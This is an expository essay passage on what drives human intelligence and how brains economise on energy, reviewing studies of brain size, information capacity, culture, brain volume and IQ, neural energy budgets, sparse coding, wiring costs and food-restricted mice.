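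The model supports the direction of Yudkowsky's inference. If better algorithms caused the growth, benefits must have risen faster than logarithmically. But the model puts almost no limit on the exponent, because nobody knows how much the algorithms improved. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument gives very little quantitative information about returns on brain size when the algorithms stay the same.

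The exponent e is the product of two elasticities, that of cognition with respect to effective tissue and that of reproductive success with respect to cognition, so it is also not the elasticity of intelligence alone. An exponent of 0.5 could mean that cognition rises in proportion to tissue and reproductive success rises as the square root of cognition, or that cognition rises as the square root of tissue and reproductive success rises in proportion to cognition. Yudkowsky illustrates the link between cognition and reproductive success with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had only one child.

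Brains could also have grown without any improvement in algorithms. If the benefit of a brain grows with the logarithm of its size, the best size is inversely proportional to the effort needed to feed each gram of tissue, so a diet that made energy four times easier to obtain would produce a brain four times as large. A greater reward for thinking would also favor larger brains. *The lemur baseline*, a study of lemur cognition, lists several rewards that biologists have proposed to explain large primate brains, including finding seasonal food and coping with rivals and allies in large groups. If success depends on outwitting rivals, the reward rises as the rivals become cleverer.

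More recent evolution is consistent with the benefits of larger brains levelling off. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that difficult childbirth had not set a hard limit on brain size and that selection for size had weakened. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the volume of the human braincase shrank over the last 10,000 years in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. More efficient algorithms could explain the decline, but so could smaller bodies or poorer nutrition. People invented writing and science over the same period, so those achievements are hard to explain by brain size.

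### New algorithms or more of the same brain

Anatomists have found much more evidence of enlargement than of new components in the human brain. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, an increase of roughly 8 billion. The cortex has the same layers in humans and other great apes, with the same proportions of cell types in them. Evolution seems to have added more of the existing modules. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation could have done this by prolonging growth before birth.

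However, the enlargement was uneven. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compared brain scans of 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans. Parts of the frontal lobe were about four times as large in area in humans, while regions that control movement or receive touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. This uneven growth changed the brain's proportions, and therefore somewhat changed its architecture, even if it added no new types of module.

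The wiring of human and chimpanzee brains also has both similarities and differences. Van den Heuvel and colleagues measured the strength of connections in 161 networks, each linked to a function such as hearing or language. The networks that were relatively strong in humans also tended to be strong in chimpanzees, with a correlation of 0.69. But the language network was stronger in humans, and the network for working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, was relatively stronger in chimpanzees. None of this rules out Yudkowsky's explanation, because two circuits can look alike on a scan and run different algorithms. But it means the case for new algorithms rests mainly on indirect arguments, such as how long evolution took.

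### Information capacity and its thresholds

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a general increase in information capacity was enough to produce human intelligence. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between its subsystems, and they attribute the increase to a genetic change. They think this difference in degree led to many abilities that seem different in kind. They therefore reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability such as grammar, tool use or understanding other minds.

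The theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and fail as the tasks become more demanding. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys watched others and learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only children aged three and four copied a three-stage solution. Language follows a similar pattern. In one project, a child and a bonobo both learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, when both were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed near 1.15. The bonobo could distinguish "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water" but struggled when a sentence named two objects to fetch.

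The theory also predicts gaps on simple learning and memory tests that need no special human skill, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report large ones.

| Task | Humans | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd object out of three, to 90% accuracy | 203 trials (ages 3–5) | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 |
| Learning to recognise pictures | More than 2,500 in about five hours | Baboons 3,500–5,000 in three to five years |
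| Remembering a sequence of tapped locations | Up to six | Baboons three or four |

These gaps are much wider than the difference in neuron numbers. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite one estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. But humans have only about ten times as many cortical neurons as rhesus monkeys, which have smaller brains than baboons. If both figures are right, memory capacity grew more than in proportion to the number of neurons. However, people bring words, schooling and years of looking at pictures to these tests, and chimpanzees can come close to human scores with enough practice. After a year of training on a test of briefly flashed numerals, chimpanzees scored within the human range with five numerals. With six, they scored 65 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for humans.

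Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how more capacity could produce new kinds of thought by considering an ideal learner with a limited memory. A learner that can hold only three items sees ABA and has no reason to suspect a repeating pattern. With room for a fourth item, it can see ABAB and store the rule "repeat AB" instead of the individual letters. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to generate a sequence. For short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise. Once memory exceeded four or five items, the model found shorter programs, which gave the learner rules it could apply to new cases.

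A smooth increase in resources could plausibly produce a sudden gain in this way, but where the threshold falls depends on what counts as an item. A person who treats a familiar phrase as one unit can hold more words in mind without having more memory. Similarly, chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" did better at comparing relations. Some of the human advantage in capacity may therefore come from language. Cantlon and Piantadosi also acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly, which makes it easy to infer greater capacity from the same performance it is meant to explain.

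### Culture and the limits of a single brain

A third explanation is that human ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, regards the human brain as essentially a scaled-up primate brain whose unusual power comes from language and the culture that language made possible. Nobody could invent a spacecraft alone from nothing, however good their brain. Each generation learns most of what it knows from others and adds a little.

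Culture can turn a small difference between the brains of two species into a large difference in ability. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of useful knowledge and passes on a fraction r of its total stock to the next. The stock eventually settles at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 10 units if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. A modest improvement in memory or speech could raise r from 0.9 to 0.99, and the group would eventually know ten times as much even though its members were no better at making discoveries.

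The best-known evidence comes from Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, which include learning by imitation, the children averaged about 74 per cent correct and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. Herrmann's group concluded that humans have a special aptitude for learning from others, which lets them acquire their other abilities from their culture.

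The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same tests had results largely comparable to those of the apes. If the tests barely distinguish monkeys from apes, they may miss a difference between apes and children. The toddlers were also far from mature, whereas many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults.

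The child and the bonobo are a better test of whether culture explains the difference, because they had similar experience with language and the child still did better. A comparison of one child and one animal is weak evidence by itself, but Cantlon and Piantadosi also observe that apes do not reach a child's level even when people give them more opportunities to learn from others. Something about the human brain therefore lets humans benefit more from culture. Cantlon and Piantadosi say their theory is compatible with cultural explanations in which better learning and memory came first.

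The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for two imaginary cases.

| Explanation | Chimpanzee brain enlarged to human size, design unchanged | Human who grows up without inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Still far less capable than a human | Still far more capable than a chimpanzee |
| Greater information capacity | Close to human, if the extra tissue adds enough capacity | Learns and remembers much better than a chimpanzee, but lacks the help of language |
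| Accumulated culture | Human achievements only after generations of shared learning | Only moderately more capable than a chimpanzee |

These explanations also have different implications for whether intelligence is proportional to computing resources. If algorithms caused most of the gap, we can learn little from the human advantage about how much enlarging a brain of fixed design improves ability, and the improvement could be very small. If capacity caused most of it, adding capacity should improve performance on complex tasks only slightly below a threshold, but greatly as a brain crosses it. If culture did, an individual's capability may rise slowly with the number of neurons while the group's knowledge rises steeply, so the answer depends on whether we measure a person or a civilisation.

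It may be impossible to say exactly how much of human ability comes from better brains and how much from shared knowledge. Yudkowsky describes it as depending on both. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between brains, and a lone human would never build a power station. He also considers whether the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain that larger brains could not repeat. If the first trace of accumulation brought most of the benefit, minds with better communication would gain little more. In the model above, however, the largest gains come as transmission approaches perfection. Yudkowsky notes that the printing press brought very large gains long after speech and writing, and he doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

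### Brain size and test scores among people

Comparing people avoids some of these complications, because everyone belongs to one species and most people share a language and schooling with many others. Since the late twentieth century, researchers have been able to measure the volume of living brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The earliest such study in healthy men reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ, but most later studies found weaker correlations.

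*Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24, with signs that researchers had often left small correlations unpublished. In *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017), Gignac and Bates objected that this figure mixed healthy people with patients, ignored the quality of the IQ tests and did not correct for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores. They obtained 0.31 and thought the best tests would give about 0.40.

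Two larger analyses have since supported the lower figure. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) used a single large British sample, followed a preregistered plan and adjusted for height, sex, age and social background. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples and repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The resulting estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26.

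| Analysis | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis | More than 8,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Gignac and Bates | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) | More than 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.24, differences in brain volume account for 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 per cent, of the variance in test scores. Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ would be about 14.6 points instead of the usual 15. People whose brain volume is one standard deviation above the mean would score 3.6 points higher on average.

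Brain size may not account for all of those 3.6 points. Yudkowsky notes that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could increase both brain volume and IQ. Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don't Mean Higher IQ* reports that men have larger brains than women on average but do not have higher overall IQs, and that people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, usually score below average. Pietschnig concludes that the structure of the brain matters more than its size. Megalencephaly is weak evidence about healthy brains, because a disorder that enlarges the brain may also damage it.

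Among chimpanzees, too, those with higher general intelligence scores tended to have larger brains (Hopkins, Li and Roberts, 2018, *More intelligent chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) have larger brains and increased cortical thickness*). Schooling and social class cannot explain that correlation, although health and early care might.

A weak correlation between brain size and intelligence within a species is compatible with a large effect between species, because sizes vary much more between species. Suppose a standard deviation of brain volume is about 10 per cent of the average. A fourfold difference in volume is then between 14 and 15 successive increases of 10 per cent, which at 3.6 IQ points each would add up to about 52 points. This is a long extrapolation on a scale designed for people, and it treats the whole correlation as causal. Even a 52-point difference would leave much of the gap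 between humans and apes unexplained, since many people with IQs near 50 speak in sentences and language-trained apes do not.

### Why people with similar brains differ so much

The AI researcher Beren Millidge presents these facts as a puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. In machine learning, a small increase in a model's size barely improves its performance. The published constants for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply that 10 per cent more parameters would reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited size by about 3 per cent, and the total loss by little more than 0.1 per cent. Human brain volumes vary less than twofold. If brains follow similar laws, people should perform almost identically, but they seem to differ enormously in what they can understand and invent.

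Millidge treats brain volume as a rough equivalent of parameter count, but he adds that mutations affecting how densely neurons are packed could give people with equal brain volumes different numbers of neurons. Some counts suggest that the number of cortical neurons varies twofold between people. Under the same scaling law, doubling the parameters would remove about a fifth of the loss that comes from limited size. This would make the differences in ability less puzzling but not fully explain them, and researchers have found only a moderate link between people's neuron numbers and their performance.

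Millidge suggests that there may be no contradiction, because scaling laws predict loss, whereas we observe success at tasks. Near the human level, many tasks may be similar in difficulty, so that a tiny reduction in loss makes many of them solvable. If the number of solvable tasks grew fast enough, it could cancel the diminishing returns and rise in proportion to parameters. This fits the earlier point that a small fall in average loss can include many new skills. But if brain size caused the variation, people with larger brains would have a large and obvious advantage, yet size explains only about 6 per cent of the variance in scores. Having many tasks of similar difficulty can amplify differences between people, but something other than brain size must produce most of those differences.

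Alternatively, the differences may be small and only look large. Test makers choose questions that only some people answer correctly, leaving out the many things that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face, and the many that nobody can. IQ scores are also scaled to a fixed spread, which hides how similar people may be in absolute terms. Millidge accepts part of this but doubts that it explains everything, because the ability to make technological advances matters outside any test. Such achievements can also exaggerate differences, since the first person to make a discovery gets the credit even if a rival was a month behind. One reader of his post suggested that people also vary in how much existing knowledge they can absorb, which would let a small advantage in learning accumulate over a lifetime.

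Harmful mutations are another possible explanation. On this view, everyone carries many slightly damaging genetic variants, and differences in their number and severity make brains of the same size work more or less well. The sum of many small effects would also produce the bell curve of test scores. Millidge guesses that the mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would do little harm to a one-step task, such as recognising an object, but much more to a long chain of reasoning, where errors compound as in the earlier example of hourly success rates. Noise could also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because a brain with noisier signals needs longer to be sure of what it perceives.

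Finally, people's brains may differ in architecture, so that some follow a better scaling curve than others. Millidge thinks this less likely, because he would expect large differences in design to show up on brain scans and to divide people into distinct types, though he allows that scans could miss differences in fine wiring. Van den Heuvel and colleagues identified the connections whose strength best predicted cognitive scores in 480 people, then used them to predict the scores of 572 others. The correlation was 0.09, which explains less than 1 per cent of the variance. The same connections predicted scores in 45 chimpanzees with a correlation of 0.33, though with so few animals the true value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.57. Either wiring between regions matters little for differences among people, or MRI is too coarse to measure the features that matter.

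*What single neurons can tell us* discusses research linking higher IQ to differences in the shape of pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron. These differences may let the cells process signals faster, but the paper adds that such features account for a minority of the variation in IQ scores.

Another reader compared people to networks trained with slightly different settings, such as the rate at which connections change during learning. Small genetic changes could alter these settings slightly, and Millidge agreed that this explained a continuous range of ability better than separate designs would. If architecture includes the learning rule, as it does in C = f(R, A), these settings are part of it. So are the noise levels in Millidge's account of harmful mutations, if they come from how neurons connect and signal. On this view, both explanations attribute differences in ability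 largely to how efficiently people use similar resources. The neural efficiency hypothesis, that abler people's brains use less energy on the same problem, is a similar explanation.

Millidge favours a combination of closely spaced tasks and harmful mutations as the explanation, and thinks the differences are somewhat exaggerated. Ability correlates only weakly with brain volume, which supports the main part of this explanation, that most variation comes from something other than size. But differences in education, health and interests could produce the same weak correlation, so it isn't specific evidence for mutations. One reader pointed out that a child who enjoys mathematics will practise it constantly, so genes can affect the data a brain learns from as well as the brain itself.

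If the mutation hypothesis is right and every human brain carries hundreds of small defects, a machine without them could match an ordinary person with fewer computing resources than the brain has. With the same resources, it might surpass anyone who has ever lived. Forecasters sometimes assume that a machine with the brain's resources and equally good algorithms would perform at the human level, so they could be underestimating what it would achieve.

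## How brains reduce the cost of thinking

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy, roughly 500 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. In other vertebrates, the brain uses 2 to 10 per cent of the body's energy. An animal has to find food to supply this energy, so natural selection favours any change to the brain's architecture that lets it do the same mental work with less.

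### What each neuron costs

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) argued that the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has so many neurons. Herculano-Houzel combined published measurements of glucose use in awake animals with her own neuron counts for three rodent and three primate species.

| Species | Neurons in the brain | Glucose per gram of brain (µmol per minute) | Glucose per billion neurons (µmol per minute) |
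|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.4 |

A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, but energy use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold across the six species and shows no trend with brain size. Total energy use is almost exactly proportional to the number of neurons, with an elasticity of 0.988. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any of these brains.

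Energy use rises more slowly with brain size than with neuron number. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007) found that energy use scales with brain volume to the power of 0.86, so a brain 100 times as large uses only about 50 times as much energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this to larger brains usually having fewer neurons per gram.

Her rule also depends on where the neurons are. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. A single average works for most mammals because their ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is fairly constant, but elephants have an unusually large share of their neurons in the cerebellum. At the average rate, an elephant's 257 billion neurons would use about 1,500 kilocalories a day. Using a separate rate for each region lowers the estimate for both together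 to a little over 300, about the same as for a human, who has a third as many neurons. However, nobody has measured these rates in elephants, and the ones used here come from rodents and primates.

A brain's energy use can therefore be proportional to its number of neurons even if its capability is not. If capability rose as the square root of the number of neurons, an animal would need four times as many neurons, and four times as much food for its brain, to become twice as capable. Using each neuron more efficiently could bring the same gain without the extra food.

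### Where the energy goes

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell. A spike begins when sodium ions flow into the neuron through channels in its membrane. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* explains that this flow uses no ATP, the cell's fuel, because the cell has already built up a difference in concentration between inside and outside. The cell uses ATP afterwards, when molecular pumps restore the difference. Each pump cycle uses one molecule of ATP to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in.

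When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually releases a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron. More sodium flows in through them, and that neuron also has to pump it out. Even a silent neuron leaks, so it needs some pumping to stay ready to fire.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy each neural process uses, and found that spikes use the most. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised the figures for the cortex.

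| Use of signalling energy | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Staying ready to fire | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter chemicals | at least 3% | 9% |

The earlier budget relied on an estimate from the squid's giant nerve fibre, in which each spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. Later measurements in mammalian cortex gave only 1.24 times the minimum. The channels in mammalian neurons open and close with less overlap, so these neurons send the same kind of signal with less than a third of the sodium.

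The revised budget assumes that a neuron fires four times a second. At that rate, it uses about four times as much signalling energy on activity as on maintaining its resting state, so one spike and its after-effects use about as much energy as one second of rest.

In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the human cortex's energy consumption to estimate how many spikes it can sustain. AI Impacts, a research group, reports his result as about 0.16 spikes per second for an average cortical neuron, or one every six seconds. Lennie concluded that the cortex may be able to keep fewer than 1 per cent of its neurons substantially active at once. The estimated rate depends on how much energy a spike uses, an estimate that researchers have revised before, but AI Impacts considers an average much above one spike per second unlikely.

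### Sparse activity

If spikes use a lot of energy, a brain can save energy by representing things with few of them, which is called sparse coding. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) showed that the code that can represent the most is generally not the best once energy use is considered, and that neurons should fire less often as activity requires more energy.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that in each short interval a neuron is either active, with probability p, or silent. The most information its state can carry, in bits, is

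H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when p = 0.5, because the neuron's state is then hardest to guess. A neuron that is nearly always silent carries less information on average, but it also uses much less energy. If a silent interval uses 1 unit of energy and an active one uses 100, the average energy use is 1 + 99p. Efficiency is H(p) divided by this average. *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches* adapts this measure from Levy and Baxter for whole populations of neurons.

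| Probability of being active, p | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | Neurons needed for 1,000 bits | Energy needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50.5 | 0.020 | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 10.9 | 0.043 | 2,130 | 23,200 |
| 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 4,780 | 20,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.041 | 12,380 | 24,600 |

Efficiency peaks at about p = 0.033, where neurons convey 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy as at p = 0.5. Values between 0.03 and 0.04 are almost as efficient. Below the peak, neurons are silent so often that keeping them ready uses more energy than their reduced activity saves.

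To carry the same information, the most energy-efficient design uses only 40 per cent as much energy as the p = 0.5 design but needs almost five times as many neurons. Which design is better depends on whether energy or neurons are scarcer. It also depends on factors the calculation leaves out, such as the resources needed to build the extra neurons and the space they take up in the skull.

The ratio of 100 is a reasonable guess for intervals of a hundredth of a second, if a spike uses as much energy as a second of rest. The best neuron would then fire about 3.3 times a second. With a ratio of 10, the best value of p rises to about 0.16, and if activity used no more energy than rest, it would be 0.5. Sparse coding therefore saves energy because neurons use more of it when active than at rest. It would save none in a machine whose parts use the same power whether active or not.

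A brain can represent each thing with a combination of neurons while keeping only a small fraction of them active at a time. A group of 100 neurons has 100 possible states if exactly one is active, but about 17 trillion if exactly ten are. Attwell and Laughlin predicted distributed codes like this, with at most 15 per cent of neurons active at once.

The calculation gives an upper limit, because it assumes that neurons are independent and that the cells reading them make no mistakes. Real neurons are noisy and often fire together, which reduces how much information they can carry. Low average firing rates also do not prove that brains use sparse codes, since neurons can fire rarely for other reasons. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* notes that the sparse coding hypothesis is still unconfirmed for the cortex.

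Synapses may save energy in a similar way. Many of them often fail, at random, to pass on a spike. *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures* (Levy and Baxter, 2002) argues that these failures can make neurons more energy-efficient. A neuron combines many inputs into a single output, which cannot carry all the information that arrives. If the output would lose some of that information anyway, the neuron can save energy by not receiving every spike.

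### Short wires and a few long ones

Connections also use energy and space. A longer fibre needs more material, has more membrane to keep charged and takes longer to deliver signals. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Theorists such as Dmitri Chklovskii have therefore explained much of the brain's layout as a way to keep wiring short, by placing neurons that communicate often close together.

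In a network with only short connections, however, signals between distant neurons must pass through many others. Directly connecting every pair of neurons in a ring of 1,000 would take 499,500 links. If each neuron connects only to its 50 nearest neighbours on either side, the ring needs just 50,000 links, but a signal may need ten steps to cross it. Dividing the ring into ten fully connected groups of 100, with one link between each pair of groups, takes 49,545 links. No signal then needs more than three steps, almost entirely because of the 45 links between groups.

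All communication between groups has to pass through these few links, so the design works well only if most communication happens within groups. This requires the groups to do different jobs. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that a cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and that they could not be as well connected as the mouse's if the design stayed the same. He says large brains instead place neurons with similar functions in densely connected regions, with fewer direct links between regions. Dividing work between the left and right hemispheres likewise reduces the communication needed between them. On this account, a large brain may need more specialised regions just to keep working at its size, so having them does not necessarily make it more intelligent.

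Specialisation can also reduce the number of spikes. *Less is More* (2020) simulated 50,000 neurons spread over a flat surface and gradually replaced links between groups of neurons with links within groups. This reduced both the length of wiring and the energy used for spikes. But when the links between groups became too weak, the network sometimes failed to sustain its own activity.

Brains do not minimise the length of their wiring. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018) reviews calculations of how much shorter the wiring could be if the parts were rearranged but every connection were kept. The reduction was 32 per cent for the areas of a macaque's cortex and 48 per cent for the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The review presents this as early evidence that brains trade off short wiring against efficient communication, a view that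 Ed Bullmore and Olaf Sporns set out in 2012.

The rearrangements alone are weak evidence for that view, because they would leave the number of steps between any two neurons unchanged. Something else might explain the parts' positions, such as the location of the eyes and muscles or the order in which the brain grows. Computer models also covered in the review are better evidence, because they produced networks more like real brains when they rewarded efficient communication as well as short wiring.

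Some studies of people suggest that long links in the brain are worth the extra wiring. Scientific American reports that Emiliano Santarnecchi found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and that Bullmore's group found better working memory in people with more direct communication. Bullmore concluded that intelligence means "you can't simply minimize wiring". However, his study had only 29 participants, and in the much larger sample described in the previous section, the strength of particular connections explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in cognitive scores. Long links are therefore more convincing as an explanation of how brains work in general than of why some people are more able than others.

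### Sending only prediction errors

A brain can also save energy by not sending information the receiver can predict. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, and most of what the eye sees now resembles what it saw a moment ago. In predictive coding, the receiver predicts the next signal and the sender transmits only the difference between the prediction and the actual signal.

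Suppose a sensor measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Sending each reading in full takes 8 bits. If the reading stays the same 90 per cent of the time and otherwise moves up or down by one step with equal probability, sending only the changes can take as little as about 0.57 bits per reading on average, a fourteenth as many. The receiver can reconstruct every value from the starting point and the changes. Neurons could similarly stay silent while the prediction is right, so predictive coding can also make activity sparse.

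In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the visual cortex works on several levels, with higher areas sending predictions down to lower ones and the lower areas sending back only the errors. The scheme needs extra neurons to compute the predictions and extra connections to carry them, so it saves energy only when the world is predictable enough to make up for the energy they use. It is well established that neurons in the eye respond more to contrast and change than to steady light, but much less certain that the whole cortex runs on prediction errors.

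### Mice with less food

The energy-saving features described so far are permanent features of the brain, and it is difficult to prove that they evolved because they save energy. An experiment on mice provides more direct evidence, because it shows the brain giving up some precision when food is scarce. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) let one group of adult male mice eat as much as they wanted and restricted another group's food for two to three weeks, until those mice had lost 15 per cent of their weight. All the mice ate their fill before the recordings, so immediate hunger could not explain the results.

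The researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. In the food-restricted mice, the currents into these neurons through excitatory synapses were 29 per cent smaller, which reduced the ATP needed to reverse them by the same proportion. Yet the neurons fired as often as before.

They could do so because two other properties had changed. The neurons' electrical resistance had risen by 22 per cent, so a given current changed their voltage more. Their resting voltage had also moved 6 or 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike. Weaker inputs could therefore still make the neurons fire, but so could random fluctuations.

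The drawback was a loss of precision. Neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice they fired for a 32 per cent wider range of angles. The researchers could use the activity of many neurons to tell an outdoor scene from one in the home cage equally well in food-restricted and well-fed mice, but they were worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place in the food-restricted mice.

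The animals' behaviour showed a similar pattern. Mice had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. Both groups learned the task equally well, and both did worse as the angles of the stripes became more alike. The food-restricted mice did significantly worse than the other group when the angles differed by 7.5 degrees, but not when they differed by 10 or 5.

The results show that the return on energy can depend heavily on the task. The last 29 per cent of synaptic energy brought no measurable benefit in telling very different scenes apart, so the elasticity there was close to zero, but it clearly helped with fine distinctions. A test with only easy items would have made the well-fed brain seem to be wasting energy.

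The loss of precision also seems to be a regulated response rather than simply the result of too little energy. Food restriction had lowered the mice's levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. When the researchers restored normal leptin levels for ten days, the mice were still short of food, but their neurons became as precise as those of well-fed mice. Padamsey and colleagues also describe experiments in which starved fruit flies shut down the pathways for long-term memory. When researchers switched these pathways back on, the flies formed memories again but were less likely to survive.

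The effect is weaker in females. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) had to cut females' food considerably more than males' to produce the same weight loss, and the females' leptin levels did not fall significantly.

| Change with food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
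| ATP use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Neurons' selectivity for angles | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

The changes in females were in the same direction and, in the cortex, about half as large. The cortical measurements used only seven to twelve females per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but smaller effect, as the researchers acknowledge. It does show that losing 15 per cent of body weight does not always make the cortex save as much energy as it did in males.

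### Artificial networks with costly wiring

Researchers cannot remove the physical constraints on wiring in a living brain to see what changes, but they can add similar constraints to an artificial network. *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (Gates Cambridge, 2023) describes a 2023 study in which Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues did this. They trained networks on a simplified maze task, in which a network had to remember a goal, combine it with information about the available routes and choose the shortest path.

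Each unit of the network had a fixed position in an imaginary space. The distance between units makes no difference in an ordinary network, but here training penalised long connections, so a link had to improve performance enough to offset the penalty for its length. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) explains that the units lay on a regular three-dimensional grid and that the penalty for each link depended on its strength, its length and how easily signals could already travel between the two units through the network as a whole. If two links are otherwise equal, the penalty is four times as large for one that spans four grid steps as for one that spans a single step.

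The networks developed hubs, units with many connections that relay information to the rest. Individual units also came to respond to several kinds of information, such as the goal at one moment and the next choice at another, instead of specialising in one. Hubs and mixed responses are both common in the brains of complex animals. Akarca said that the network's overall wiring cost was much lower than in a typical AI system.

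Later studies have tried to identify which constraint produces which feature. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) compared networks that were penalized for distance, for communication or for both, and concluded that placing networks in space leads to a particular, more orderly kind of division into modules. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* replaced the imaginary grid with the real arrangement of human brain regions. Only networks with the real layout predicted the activity that scanners had measured in people. The spatial pattern appeared in these networks early in training and then partly faded as they learned the task, which fits the finding that real brains have more wiring than the minimum.

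The experiments show that constraining a network's wiring is enough to produce several brain-like features that nobody designed in. They do not show that the same pressure produced these features in evolution, since other pressures might have the same effect. Nor do they show that a brain-like layout makes a system more capable when its wiring is unconstrained. Achterberg expects robots with limited power to need brain-like structures, but he contrasts these robots with systems that run on large computing clusters and do very different tasks. Copying the brain's wiring into those systems might address a constraint they don't have.

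### The neural efficiency hypothesis

Richard Haier and colleagues found evidence in 1988 that the brains of more able people use less energy on the same problem. They used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure how much glucose each part of the brain took up while eight men solved abstract reasoning puzzles. The men who solved more puzzles used less glucose in many areas of the cortex. In a later study by Haier's group, people used less glucose while playing the computer game Tetris after several weeks of practice, although they had become far better at it.

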